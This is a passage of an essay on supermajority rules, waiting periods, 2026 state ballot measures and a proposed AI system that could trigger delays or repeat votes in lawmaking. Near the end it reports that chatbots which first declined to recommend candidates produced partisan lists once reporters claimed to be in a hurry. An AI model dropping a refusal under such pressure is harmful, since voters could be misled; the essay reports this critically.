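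This is a good defence of parliaments and a fair one of courts. Waiting periods also pass Kis's test, since they leave voters in control and can add information. In a large electorate, a supermajority passes the test only if many voters share a mistake in favour of change. Kis gives the example of voters who don't see all the taxes they pay, so they underestimate what public services cost and demand more of them than they otherwise would. That might justify a supermajority for spending measures, but not for amendments in general.

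His hope that people can agree on procedures while disagreeing on laws also seems too optimistic when everyone can see which procedure will help them. In August 2023, when both sides knew that a vote on an amendment protecting abortion was coming, Ohio's voters rejected a 60 percent threshold for constitutional amendments. Three months later they approved the abortion amendment with about 57 percent, which would have fallen short of the threshold. Under Kis's test for such cases, dissenters who have good grounds to think a better procedure was available may suspect that the majority chose the worse one for its own advantage.

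### Rules that outlive the people who chose them

Even a rule that people sincerely adopt for themselves soon restrains others. By November 2026, nobody in Florida under 38 had been old enough to vote on the state's 60 percent rule in 2006, and many older residents had moved there since then. Holmes asks more generally why a framework that Americans ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over people alive today.

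In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson calculated that most of the adults who had adopted a constitution would be dead after about nineteen years, and concluded that it should then lapse. Madison replied that whenever a constitution neared its end, factions would fight over what should replace it. He added that people who leave a law in force when they could change it have tacitly accepted it.

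When people can change a rule fairly easily, leaving it in place is reasonable evidence that they accept it. South Dakota's voters can replace their bare-majority rule for amendments by a bare majority, and they have rejected every recent attempt, so their consent is about as clear as political consent gets. Florida's voters have also left their rule in place, but repeal would fail even if 59 percent of them voted for it, so its survival is much weaker evidence that they accept it.

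The burden on later generations therefore depends on how hard the rule is to remove. A generation that dislikes a one-year wait can abolish it after waiting one year. Nevadans could drop their double vote by voting to do so twice. Only a supermajority rule lets a minority that likes it keep it indefinitely.

Regular review would give each generation a say without Jefferson's upheavals. Fourteen American states already ask voters at fixed intervals, in most cases every twenty years, whether to call a convention to revise the constitution. A state could let a bare majority decide on the same schedule whether to keep its threshold. The fixed date matters because a majority that could choose the date would hold the vote when the threshold stood in its way.

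### Voters asked to tie their own hands

On 3 November 2026 voters in several American states decided whether to accept such restraints. Eleven of the 49 states whose legislatures refer constitutional amendments to the voters already require more than a simple majority or set some other threshold, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota voters to decide on 60% supermajority requirement for constitutional amendments* (2025).

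| State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 60 percent for constitutional amendments | Rejected by about 56 to 44 percent |
| South Dakota | 60 percent for constitutional amendments | Rejected by 57.6 to 42.4 percent |
| Utah | 60 percent for citizens' initiatives on taxes | Rejected |
| California | Two thirds for local taxes that citizens propose for a specific purpose | Rejected |
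| Missouri | A harder route for citizens' initiatives | Rejected |
| Missouri | 80 percent of both chambers before legislators can propose undoing a citizens' initiative | Approved |

The North Dakota figures come from the complete but unofficial count in KFGO's *Voters reject higher bar to amend North Dakota's constitution* (2026). Winger's *Utah Voters Defeat Ballot Measure that would have Made it More Difficult* (2026) covers the Utah vote, and Yu's *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes* (2026) covers the California vote.

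Legislators put the rejected proposals on the ballot, but the proposals would mostly have restrained voters. That alone does not make a restraint illegitimate, since the people it binds may accept it as their own precaution. Many voters evidently did not see it that way. One in Bismarck told the North Dakota Monitor, whose report KFGO republished, that it was not the legislature's place to raise the bar.

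Wetsch (2026), in *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*, quotes a South Dakotan supporter who did not think the constitution should change "at the drop of a hat". A second vote would address this worry about haste without blocking a lasting majority. The amendment's sponsor, Hughes, argued in *60 percent approval threshold essential for protecting Constitution* that a constitution is a contract people rely on when they decide to live and raise families in a state. This is more an argument for protecting others than for paternalism, and it is a good reason to make basic rights hard to remove. But the threshold would have covered every amendment, including those that add rights.

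North Dakota's governor, Kelly Armstrong, complained that rich out-of-state organisations could buy their way into the constitution. Opponents replied that the threshold would let 40 percent of voters plus one block an amendment. Both campaigns relied on large donors. The Fairness Project, based in Washington, spent more than $1.9 million against the measure, and a fund aligned with Armstrong spent more than $1.5 million for it. KFGO also reports that most recent amendments in the state had won more than 60 percent. The rule would therefore have stopped few of them, good or bad, which weakens the case on both sides. Some abortion opponents supported the measure because they expected it to stop a future amendment.

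In June 2026 the same electorate had accepted a rule limiting each amendment to a single subject. That rule helps voters know what they are approving and still lets a bare majority approve it. North Dakotans were apparently willing to adopt a safeguard that made their choices clearer, but not one that could block a majority's choice.

South Dakota's vote was the third in eight years. Dakota Free Press' *Republicans Get More Backing for Amendment L/60% Threshold in Smaller Counties* (2026) recounts the earlier two. In 2018, 54.3 percent of voters rejected a 55 percent threshold for amendments. In 2022 the legislature proposed a 60 percent threshold for measures that raised taxes or committed the state to large spending, and put it to voters at the June primary, when fewer people usually vote. Two thirds voted No. The legislature may ask as often as it likes, and a single Yes by a bare majority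 would have been enough to adopt the rule, after which opponents would have needed 60 percent to reverse it.

Voters do sometimes bind themselves. Florida's did so in 2006, and Arizona's adopted a 60 percent rule for tax measures in 2022 with 50.7 percent of the vote. Party loyalty also affected the results in 2026. A political scientist whom Wetsch interviewed saw a fairly partisan split on South Dakota's ballot questions, and Republican legislators had proposed the threshold in a year when Democrats did well nationally.

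Missouri voters imposed an 80 percent threshold on their legislators for proposing to overturn a citizen-led initiative. Kohler (2026), in *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives*, explains that Republican legislators had resisted a voter-approved Medicaid expansion, repealed rules on paid sick leave and tried to undo a right to abortion. If the 80 percent counts all members, 33 of the 163 representatives or 7 of the 34 senators can now block such a proposal.

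Here voters are binding others, but the usual objection doesn't apply, because legislators hold their power on the voters' behalf. A people that limits its agents is closer to Ulysses giving orders to his crew than to a guardian restraining a ward. The rule does have a drawback for voters. If most Missourians come to regret an initiative, their representatives will find it very hard to put a repeal before them, and somebody will have to collect signatures instead. The rule remains soft toward voters as long as that route stays open to a bare majority, which is one reason it matters that the harder route for initiatives was rejected.

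### Should a threshold have to meet itself?

Florida's 60 percent rule won about 58 percent of the vote in 2006, so it would have failed its own test. So would the Arizona rule and California's Proposition 13 of 1978, which required two thirds for certain local taxes and passed with about 65 percent. The South Dakota amendment needed only a simple majority to pass, which News From The States called ironic. The United States Constitution took effect after nine of the thirteen states (69 percent) had ratified it, although amending it takes three quarters. By contrast, Sweden's new two-thirds rule easily won two thirds in parliament, which adopted it without a referendum.

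A proposed amendment to California's constitution, ACA 13, would have required any initiative that raised a voting threshold to pass by that same threshold. The legislature approved it in 2023 for a later ballot and withdrew it on 25 June 2026. Packham (2026), in *Legislature Cuts Deal With Vote Threshold Proponents*, describes the bargain behind the withdrawal. A taxpayers' group gave up an initiative that would have cancelled some existing local taxes, and the legislature put a milder two-thirds rule before the voters, who rejected it in November. Packham's organisation, which represents local agencies, had supported ACA 13. The taxpayers' group, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, called the amendment a "poison pill" in *Taxpayers Win in Sacramento With Unprecedented Support for Two-Thirds Vote Requirement* (2026), saying it could have made it permanently much harder to protect taxpayers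 by initiative.

The best argument for requiring a threshold to pass by the same majority it imposes is that its supporters cannot easily reject the requirement. If a bare majority is too fickle to be trusted to amend the constitution, it is too fickle to be trusted to change the rules for amending it. The requirement would also make a threshold as hard to adopt as to repeal. Florida adopted its 60 percent rule in 2006 with 42 percent opposed. Opponents needed to gain 18 points to repeal it, because repeal takes 60 percent. They would have needed a little more than 8 if a bare majority were enough.

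The argument against ACA 13 is that people should follow the existing rules until they change them, and that the number of votes a proposal needs shouldn't depend on its content. ACA 13 would also have violated its own principle, because it would have imposed a two-thirds requirement on some initiatives while needing only a bare majority to pass.

In 2004, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied which voting rules would survive a vote on their own replacement. According to Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, they found that if one rule governs both ordinary decisions and its own replacement, only simple majority is stable. The reason is clearest when voters are alike. Suppose five people each support half of all proposals, at random, and want to be on the winning side as often as possible. Each of them wins about 69 percent of the time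 under simple majority, about 63 percent if a proposal needs four votes, and about 53 percent if it needs all five. All five would therefore vote to abandon either of the stricter rules, which is enough even if the change must be unanimous.

South Dakota's simple majority fits this result, but Florida's threshold has lasted for twenty years. Real voters differ from the five in the example. Some are mostly content with existing law and gain from a rule that favours it, and others fear one particular change more than they value winning most of the time. If repealing a 60 percent rule also takes 60 percent, the rule survives as long as a little more than 40 percent of voters support it.

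Stability is also a poor test of a rule's fairness. Gafni extends the model to rules that give some voters more say than others. Under simple majority, three of the five could vote to disenfranchise the other two. Each of the three would then win 75 percent of the time instead of 69. Gafni proves that in one version of the model, only a dictatorship is stable. Voters who look ahead may refuse to disenfranchise anyone, for fear of losing their own votes next. But the example supports giving rules on who may vote more protection than a bare majority provides, as many constitutions do.

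Barberà and Jackson also allowed constitutions to use one rule for ordinary decisions and another for changing that rule. Gafni doubts that this protects much, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers may be able to make the higher rule ineffective. Separate rules could still solve the problem of the self-protecting threshold if, contrary to usual practice, removing the threshold required a smaller majority than passing a decision under it.

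Suppose Florida kept its 60 percent threshold for amendments but let voters repeal that threshold by bare majorities at two successive general elections. A majority below 60 percent that formed during one heated campaign still could not pass an amendment. But the 57 percent who supported abortion rights in 2024 could repeal the threshold with votes in 2026 and 2028, then pass their amendment in 2030 if they still wanted it.

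## Delays and repeated votes set off by an AI system

Some of the devices described so far apply to every decision of a certain kind, so they delay sound decisions along with rash ones. Others are used only when an official calls for them, and officials may do so only when they dislike the result, as governments did with second referendums on European treaties. An AI system that checked every bill and ballot question against published criteria might avoid both faults. Before anyone knew which side would benefit, it could flag the decisions that need another look.

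No legislature appears to have given an AI system the power to delay a law or require another vote. Recent work on AI in lawmaking deals mostly with drafting, summarising and public consultation, and does not seem to propose such a power.

### What AI already does in lawmaking

The closest working example is a modest one in the British House of Commons, where MPs may not keep asking what a minister has already answered. Staff there use an AI feature that lists earlier written questions at least 80 percent similar to a new one. When an MP asked how accurate the feature was, the House gave no error rate in its reply, published in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026). It said the tool was helpful for spotting near-identical texts and that staff still review the questions and decide whether the rule applies.

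*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents debated legal proposals. The output included a list of articles on which people would have to arbitrate. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) suggests AI tools that summarise the main issues in a law or help citizens identify them. Neither the list nor these tools change when a vote takes place.

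Politicians have been wary of going further. In November 2026 Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, told members that AI could help them draft amendments but they had to remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*). The Parliament is preparing new rules on the subject, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*).

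The lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives are struggling with a flood of AI-generated bills full of errors, according to a Politico report that Moon (2026) summarises in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. If legislatures receive more text than people can read, they have more reason to screen it automatically and to expect constant alarms from the screening.

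### The parts of an AI trigger

Whoever designs such a device has to settle five things:

- what the system watches, such as the text of bills, the timetable, campaign claims or economic forecasts;
- what it must find before anything happens;
- who confirms the finding;
- what follows, such as a delay, a second vote or a higher threshold;
- who can cancel the consequence.

Suppose that before a final vote, a parliament has an AI system compare the bill with the last version that members had at least three days to read. If the system finds a new clause that affects basic rights or spending, a clerk checks the two versions. If the clerk confirms the finding, the speaker postpones the vote for three days, unless two thirds of the members vote to go ahead.

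Now suppose the system looks for laws that will make the country poorer, and nothing else changes. The members still wait three days, but for a completely different reason.

### Defects in the choosing and bad outcomes

A late change to the text impairs how members choose, because they may not know what they are voting on. A three-day delay lets them find out. This fits Feinberg's rule that others may stop a person briefly to establish whether a choice is voluntary. Someone who delays a law because it is forecast to do harm is interfering because they judge the choice itself to be bad, which is a hard paternalist reason even if the delay is mild.

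| What the system finds | Defect or outcome | Can a person check it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| The text changed after members last had time to read it | Defect | Yes, by comparing versions |
| The ballot question leaves out part of the amendment | Defect | Yes |
| Many voters heard a false claim | Defect | The claim, often; its effect on votes, hardly ever |
| Most voters do not know what the proposal would do | Defect | With a survey |
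| The law will raise unemployment | Outcome | No |
| The law is unjust | Outcome | No, because people disagree about justice |

The defects at the top of the table are the easiest to justify as triggers, but detecting them takes the least AI. Anyone could have seen without AI that more than a million Virginians had voted before their legislature first approved the redistricting amendment. AI would help most with defects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a system could flag a clause on page 900 of a finance bill that repeals a protection in another law, and a clerk could confirm this in a few minutes.

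Campaign falsehoods are harder to handle because deciding that a claim is false, reached many people and mattered to them takes judgement at every step. Waldron's objection to handing judgement over to judges therefore applies to the system too. Many disputed claims are also predictions. "This treaty will cost every household a thousand pounds" may turn out wrong without being a lie, and a system that treats it as a falsehood is comparing one forecast with another.

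Letting an AI system trigger a delay or repeated vote when it finds defects in how voters decided can also become a cover for judging outcomes. If the criteria are loose, people who dislike a law can justify a delay by pointing to confusion among its supporters, since some voters will be confused about any law. The safeguard is to apply the same criteria to winning and losing proposals.

### If the AI forecasts better than any voter

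The strongest argument against this distinction comes from Mill's own example. The officer stops the man at the bridge because he forecasts that it will probably collapse, and he infers that the man does not know the danger. Suppose an AI system had a long record of predicting the effects of laws better than any voter or minister. If it forecast that a popular pension law would bankrupt the pension fund, a sensible observer would suspect that supporters had not seen the danger, since few people want that outcome. A short delay would then be a way to find out what they know, and ignoring the best available evidence would seem unreasonable.

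This argument works when the system predicts that a measure will defeat its supporters' own aims. If a government promises that a rent law will increase the number of flats and the system predicts a decrease, the supporters may be mistaken about a fact that matters to them. The argument does not work when supporters know the drawbacks and accept them. Voters may prefer independence to higher incomes, or privacy to a lower crime rate. To classify their choice as a grave mistake, the system would need a rule for weighing income against independence. Forecasting cannot provide that rule, so whoever wrote it would be deciding the question for the voters.

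Whether a delay is soft or hard paternalism is better judged by what ends it than by whether the AI system used a forecast. If the authorities publish the forecast, give people time to discuss it and then accept whatever they decide, the forecast has served as a warning. If the delay lasts until the forecast improves or enough people change their minds, it is hard paternalism.

A defender of outcome triggers could answer that a three-day delay is so slight that its reason hardly matters, much as Arneson defends slight infringements that prevent great harm. This is convincing for a single three-day delay, but the reason also determines whether the delay should continue. A delay to let members read a clause has no purpose once they have read it, whereas a delay imposed because the law is harmful seems just as justified after a month.

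Proving that the system forecasts well would also take a long time. If a parliament makes 40 major decisions a year and 5 percent are grave mistakes, that gives two mistakes a year to test the system on, or 50 in 25 years. People may need another decade to agree on which decisions were mistakes, if they ever do. Decisions that the system stops can't be used to test it, because nobody learns how they would have turned out. The system's findings about defects are much easier to check, since a clerk can confirm the same day whether a clause changed.

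A parliament can publish a good forecast before the vote without giving it any power over the timetable. A delay adds anything only if the forecast comes too late for people to consider it, and a lack of time to consider relevant information is itself a defect in how they choose.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

Even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if the mistakes it looks for are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of decisions are grave mistakes, and that the system flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are grave mistakes, and the system flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 percent, are right.

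The result depends heavily on how common grave mistakes are and how often the system flags a sound decision. The table shows the share of alarms that are right if the system catches 90 percent of the mistakes.

| Grave mistakes among all decisions | 10 percent of sound decisions flagged | 5 percent flagged | 1 percent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 8% | 15% | 48% |
| 5 percent | 32% | 49% | 83% |
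| 20 percent | 69% | 82% | 96% |

An alarm that is right a third of the time can still be useful. Suppose each delay exposes half of the mistakes it is applied to and does the country harm *c*. Delaying every decision is worthwhile only if a grave mistake does more than 40 times that harm, because only one delay in 40 prevents one. If only flagged decisions wait, the threshold falls to about 6 times. A fallible alarm is therefore a reasonable way to choose which decisions should wait when a short wait does little harm, but a poor reason for any measure that does much more harm than a wait.

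A human check makes the remaining alarms more reliable if it is independent. If a clerk upholds 90 percent of the correct alarms and 10 percent of the false ones, about 50 alarms remain and 81 percent of them are right, but four or five more mistakes are missed. If the clerk tends to trust the system and upholds 90 percent of correct and false alarms alike, the share that are right stays at 32 percent. The check is most useful where the system has to point to something specific that the clerk can examine.

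False alarms also accumulate when the system checks the same bill repeatedly. If its false-alarm rate is 10 percent and its errors are independent, a sound bill checked after each of five rounds of amendment has a 41 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm.

### How reliable current systems are

Recent tests suggest that a trigger for a delay or repeated vote could not yet rely on a single answer from an AI system. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions that most people can answer, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but on average they answered every variant correctly on every attempt in only 85.8 percent of the families.

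If an AI system that triggers delays or repeated votes can clear a bill on one run and flag it on the next, the bill's sponsors will want to rerun the system until it clears the bill, and opponents until it flags it. The rules would have to fix the number of runs in advance and follow, say, the majority result. That would reduce chance errors but not errors the model makes every time.

These figures don't measure how often models misread bills, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73 percent of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, which matter little for legislation.

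The other test, which is closer to politics, covered how seven chatbots answered questions before the November midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, and McQue (2026) reported on it for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

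The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so a parliament's choice of supplier could matter more than its choice of criteria. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test did not use its website. The nonprofit said its own comparison found similar results with and without the website.

An alarm system that read only official texts would have an easier task than a chatbot searching the web, but one that looked for campaign falsehoods would face the same difficulties as the chatbot. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides, in which errors often came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-made. Bot Mutiny cites NPR as reporting that campaigns now write material in the hope that chatbots will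 repeat it. They would have even more reason to do so if a chatbot's sources could delay a law.

NPR also asked five chatbots for voting recommendations, and all declined at first. When its reporters wrote that they were in a hurry, four produced lists of candidates for a liberal and a conservative voter, though none did so for an independent. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, said a rule against recommendations "has to work every time". An AI system that triggers a delay or a repeated vote also has to work every time, and nobody with an interest in the result should be able to type instructions into it.

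### A trigger without AI: the EU's yellow card

The European Union already has a procedure in which a finding forces a review of proposed laws. Its *Protocol (No 2) on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2016) gives national parliaments eight weeks after receiving a draft law to object that it breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each country's parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two, for a total of 54 across 27 countries.

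The institution that proposed a law must review it if objections represent a third of the votes (18), or a quarter (14) for police and criminal justice. After this "yellow card" it may keep, change or withdraw its draft, but it must give reasons. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, objections that reach a majority (28) trigger an "orange card". If the European Commission then keeps the proposal, it must justify doing so, and 55 percent of the members of the Council, where governments sit, or a majority of the votes in the European Parliament can stop the proposal.

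National parliaments have rarely used the procedure. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts three yellow cards and no orange ones since 2009. After the first card, the Commission withdrew its proposal on the right to strike. After the second, the plan for a European public prosecutor went ahead in 2017 with 20 participating countries instead of all of them. The third, on workers whom companies post abroad, had no effect, despite 14 objections from 11 countries. In 2024 the Commission received 252 opinions from national parliaments, of which 14 were objections on subsidiarity, according to its *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025).

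The European Parliament attributes national parliaments' limited participation to short deadlines, a lack of transparency and the burden of the procedure, and denies that they are uninterested. It wants to extend their deadline from eight weeks to twelve. An AI system could read every proposal on the day it appeared, which would solve part of this problem. But the Commission would still review objections to its own proposals, and the Parliament found little evidence that objections lead it to change them significantly.

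The yellow card shows how to make a trigger mild. The Commission must reconsider its proposal and explain its decision, but it can still go ahead. National parliaments are supposed to object only about who should decide, not about whether the law is good, although a parliament that dislikes a law has a motive to find a breach of subsidiarity. In the only two court cases that arose from the procedure, the EU's Court of Justice found no breach.

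### Trading halts and the rush before the alarm

Stock exchanges use triggers that need no judgement. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13 percent, except near the end of the day, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent halt was triggered on four days in March 2020. The purpose resembles Madison's argument for a senate, since the halts give traders time to check whether they are reacting to news or to each other. The rule applies only to falls in the index.

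Halts may also cause some of the panic they are meant to interrupt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued in 1994 that traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt will sell before it, pushing the price towards the limit, which economists call the magnet effect. This seemed to happen in China in January 2016, after it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and closed the market after 7 percent. On both days when the halt was triggered, prices reached the 7 percent limit within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading.

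Evidence is mixed on whether traders rush to act before a price limit stops them. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay studied price limits on the Taiwan stock exchange in 2003 and found that prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but found only weak signs of this near the lower one. Abad and Pascual found no such effect on the Spanish exchange in 2007. Spain's halts were short and led to an auction, so traders had less reason to fear being shut out. How much a halt harms people, and what happens afterwards, probably affects how hard they try to get ahead of it.

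A parliamentary majority that expected an alarm would have a similar motive to vote before the system finished its check. It could also split a bill into parts, none of which meets the criteria. A short minimum interval for all bills would remove the gain from rushing and give the system time to check the text.

Opponents of a law could also trigger a delay or a second vote on purpose, a danger with no real equivalent in trading rules. If overnight amendments cause a delay, a hostile member can propose one. If a second vote follows when voters hear a falsehood, a campaign that expects to lose can spread one that favours the other side. Counting only amendments that the majority adopts would solve the first problem. There is no equally simple remedy for planted falsehoods, because it is hard to trace who started a rumour. This is a strong reason to keep campaign claims out of any automatic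 trigger.

### Four designs

An AI finding could have four kinds of consequence, which differ mainly in how much harm a false alarm does.

| Design | What a false alarm causes | Can a persistent majority get through? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises a body that may call a delay | Some extra work, or a delay if the body agrees | Yes, if the body can delay a proposal only once |
| The finding starts a delay that a majority can waive | A vote to waive, or a short delay | Yes |
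| The finding requires a second vote | A delay and a second campaign | Yes |
| The finding raises the threshold | The defeat of a proposal that has a majority | No, unless the alarm can lapse |

An AI system could advise a body that has the power to call a delay. The House of Commons uses its tool for duplicate questions this way, and a named person remains responsible. This brings back the problem of discretion, because a party that controls the body can follow the advice only when it suits the party. Requiring a five-sixths vote to dismiss an alarm, as Sweden does to waive its deadlines, would stop a smaller majority from clearing its own bills, and the duty to publish reasons would make selective use of the advice visible.

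**A delay that a majority can waive.** A majority in a hurry will usually waive the delay, so this design does little to prevent deliberate haste. It helps more when members have missed a clause, because they can wait once they learn of it, and those who vote to go ahead can no longer claim that nobody told them. The waiver should require a public vote at least a day after the system's reasons appear, since a vote within the hour would again give members too little time to read. In a referendum, nobody is well placed to waive the delay, because the voters cannot meet and the government is usually a party to the dispute.

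**A second vote** is a heavier measure, but it suits referendums, and it returns the question to the people who made the choice. To avoid the fault of the European repeat referendums, the system must finish its review before anyone counts the votes. Publishing an alarm during the campaign would help one side, and on the figures above two alarms in three would be false. The system could instead lodge its finding with a court on the eve of the vote, and the court could open it after the count, whatever the result. A second alarm on the same proposal should have no effect, because otherwise the system could hold up a persistent majority indefinitely.

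Suppose 55 percent of voters support each of the 140 flagged proposals, and each result has random noise of 2 points, as in the earlier examples. If flagged proposals need 60 percent to pass, almost all 45 mistakes fail, but so do about 94 of the 95 sound proposals. If they instead need a bare majority in a second vote, and the extra time exposes half of the mistakes, about 22 mistakes and at most one sound proposal fail.

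On these numbers, the threshold is better for the country if a grave mistake does more than about four times as much harm as losing a sound proposal. Some mistakes are that serious, so these numbers alone are not a reason to reject the design. But like any supermajority rule, it does nothing to correct the defect. A threshold that returned to half as soon as the authorities had corrected the defect would be easier to justify, but it would be a needlessly complicated waiting period.

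### Who controls the system

An AI system that triggers a delay or a repeated vote needs legitimacy, even though the consequence is mild. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which discusses replacing votes with an AI process, argues that citizens must share equally in control of collective decisions and be able to contest them, and that an AI system nobody can interpret does not allow this. The objection is weaker for a delay that people can overrule, which is far less drastic than replacing their votes, but it still applies because whoever controls the trigger decides which majorities must win a second vote.

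Ownership of the AI system matters because a small technical change can have large political effects. By moving a single cut-off, an engineer might reduce false alarms from 10 to 5 percent of sound decisions, which cuts the number of alarms from 140 to about 92. In the EU the thresholds are in a treaty. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that when a conference of national and European parliamentarians proposed lowering the yellow card to a quarter of the votes, the Commission opposed this and pointed out that it would require a treaty change. A supplier can update an AI model overnight. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the researchers found chatbots "sensitive to steering" and that the traits the chatbots associated with candidates shifted over time. A parliament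 would therefore need its own copy of the model, a public cut-off and a rule against changing either while a proposal is pending.

To contest an alarm, people need reasons that somebody can check. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises work comparing rule by experts with decisions by AI. Both promise efficiency and good evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question, and can make it harder to hold anyone accountable for them. Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, in *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament*, raise the same worry about legislatures. The worry is smallest when the finding is a pair of clauses laid side by side, because the reader does not need to know how the system found them. A model's written explanation of a forecast is much harder to test, because it may sound plausible without being the basis for the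 forecast.

A system can also be accurate overall while burdening one side more than the other. Suppose the 1,000 decisions come equally from two parties that make equally many mistakes, and the system flags 5 percent of the first party's sound decisions and 15 percent of the second's. It still produces 140 alarms, of which 32 percent are correct. But about 46 alarms concern the first party and 94 the second, and 49 percent of the first party's alarms are correct, compared with only 24 percent of the second's. Auditors would have to publish the false-alarm rate for each party. The number of alarms is not enough, because one party may really have a habit of changing texts at midnight, and a governing party proposes most of the laws. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who studies chatbots' answers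 about elections at MIT, thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias but warns voters against treating AI as neutral.

Repeals need the same scrutiny as new laws. Delays already favor the status quo, and a system that reviewed only proposals for change would favor it further. Even a well-designed system would keep this bias, because it could not easily review a parliament's failure to act, which leaves no text or vote to check.

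A people could adopt such a system as its own precaution, through a referendum or a law that says what the system looks for and what happens when it finds it. Their consent would mean more if they had seen the system work. A parliament could first run it for a few years without letting it delay or repeat any vote, and publish its findings after each vote so that everyone could count the errors and see whom they affected. After that, the system's authority could lapse every few years unless a bare majority renewed it. The system should not be able to flag the vote on its own renewal.
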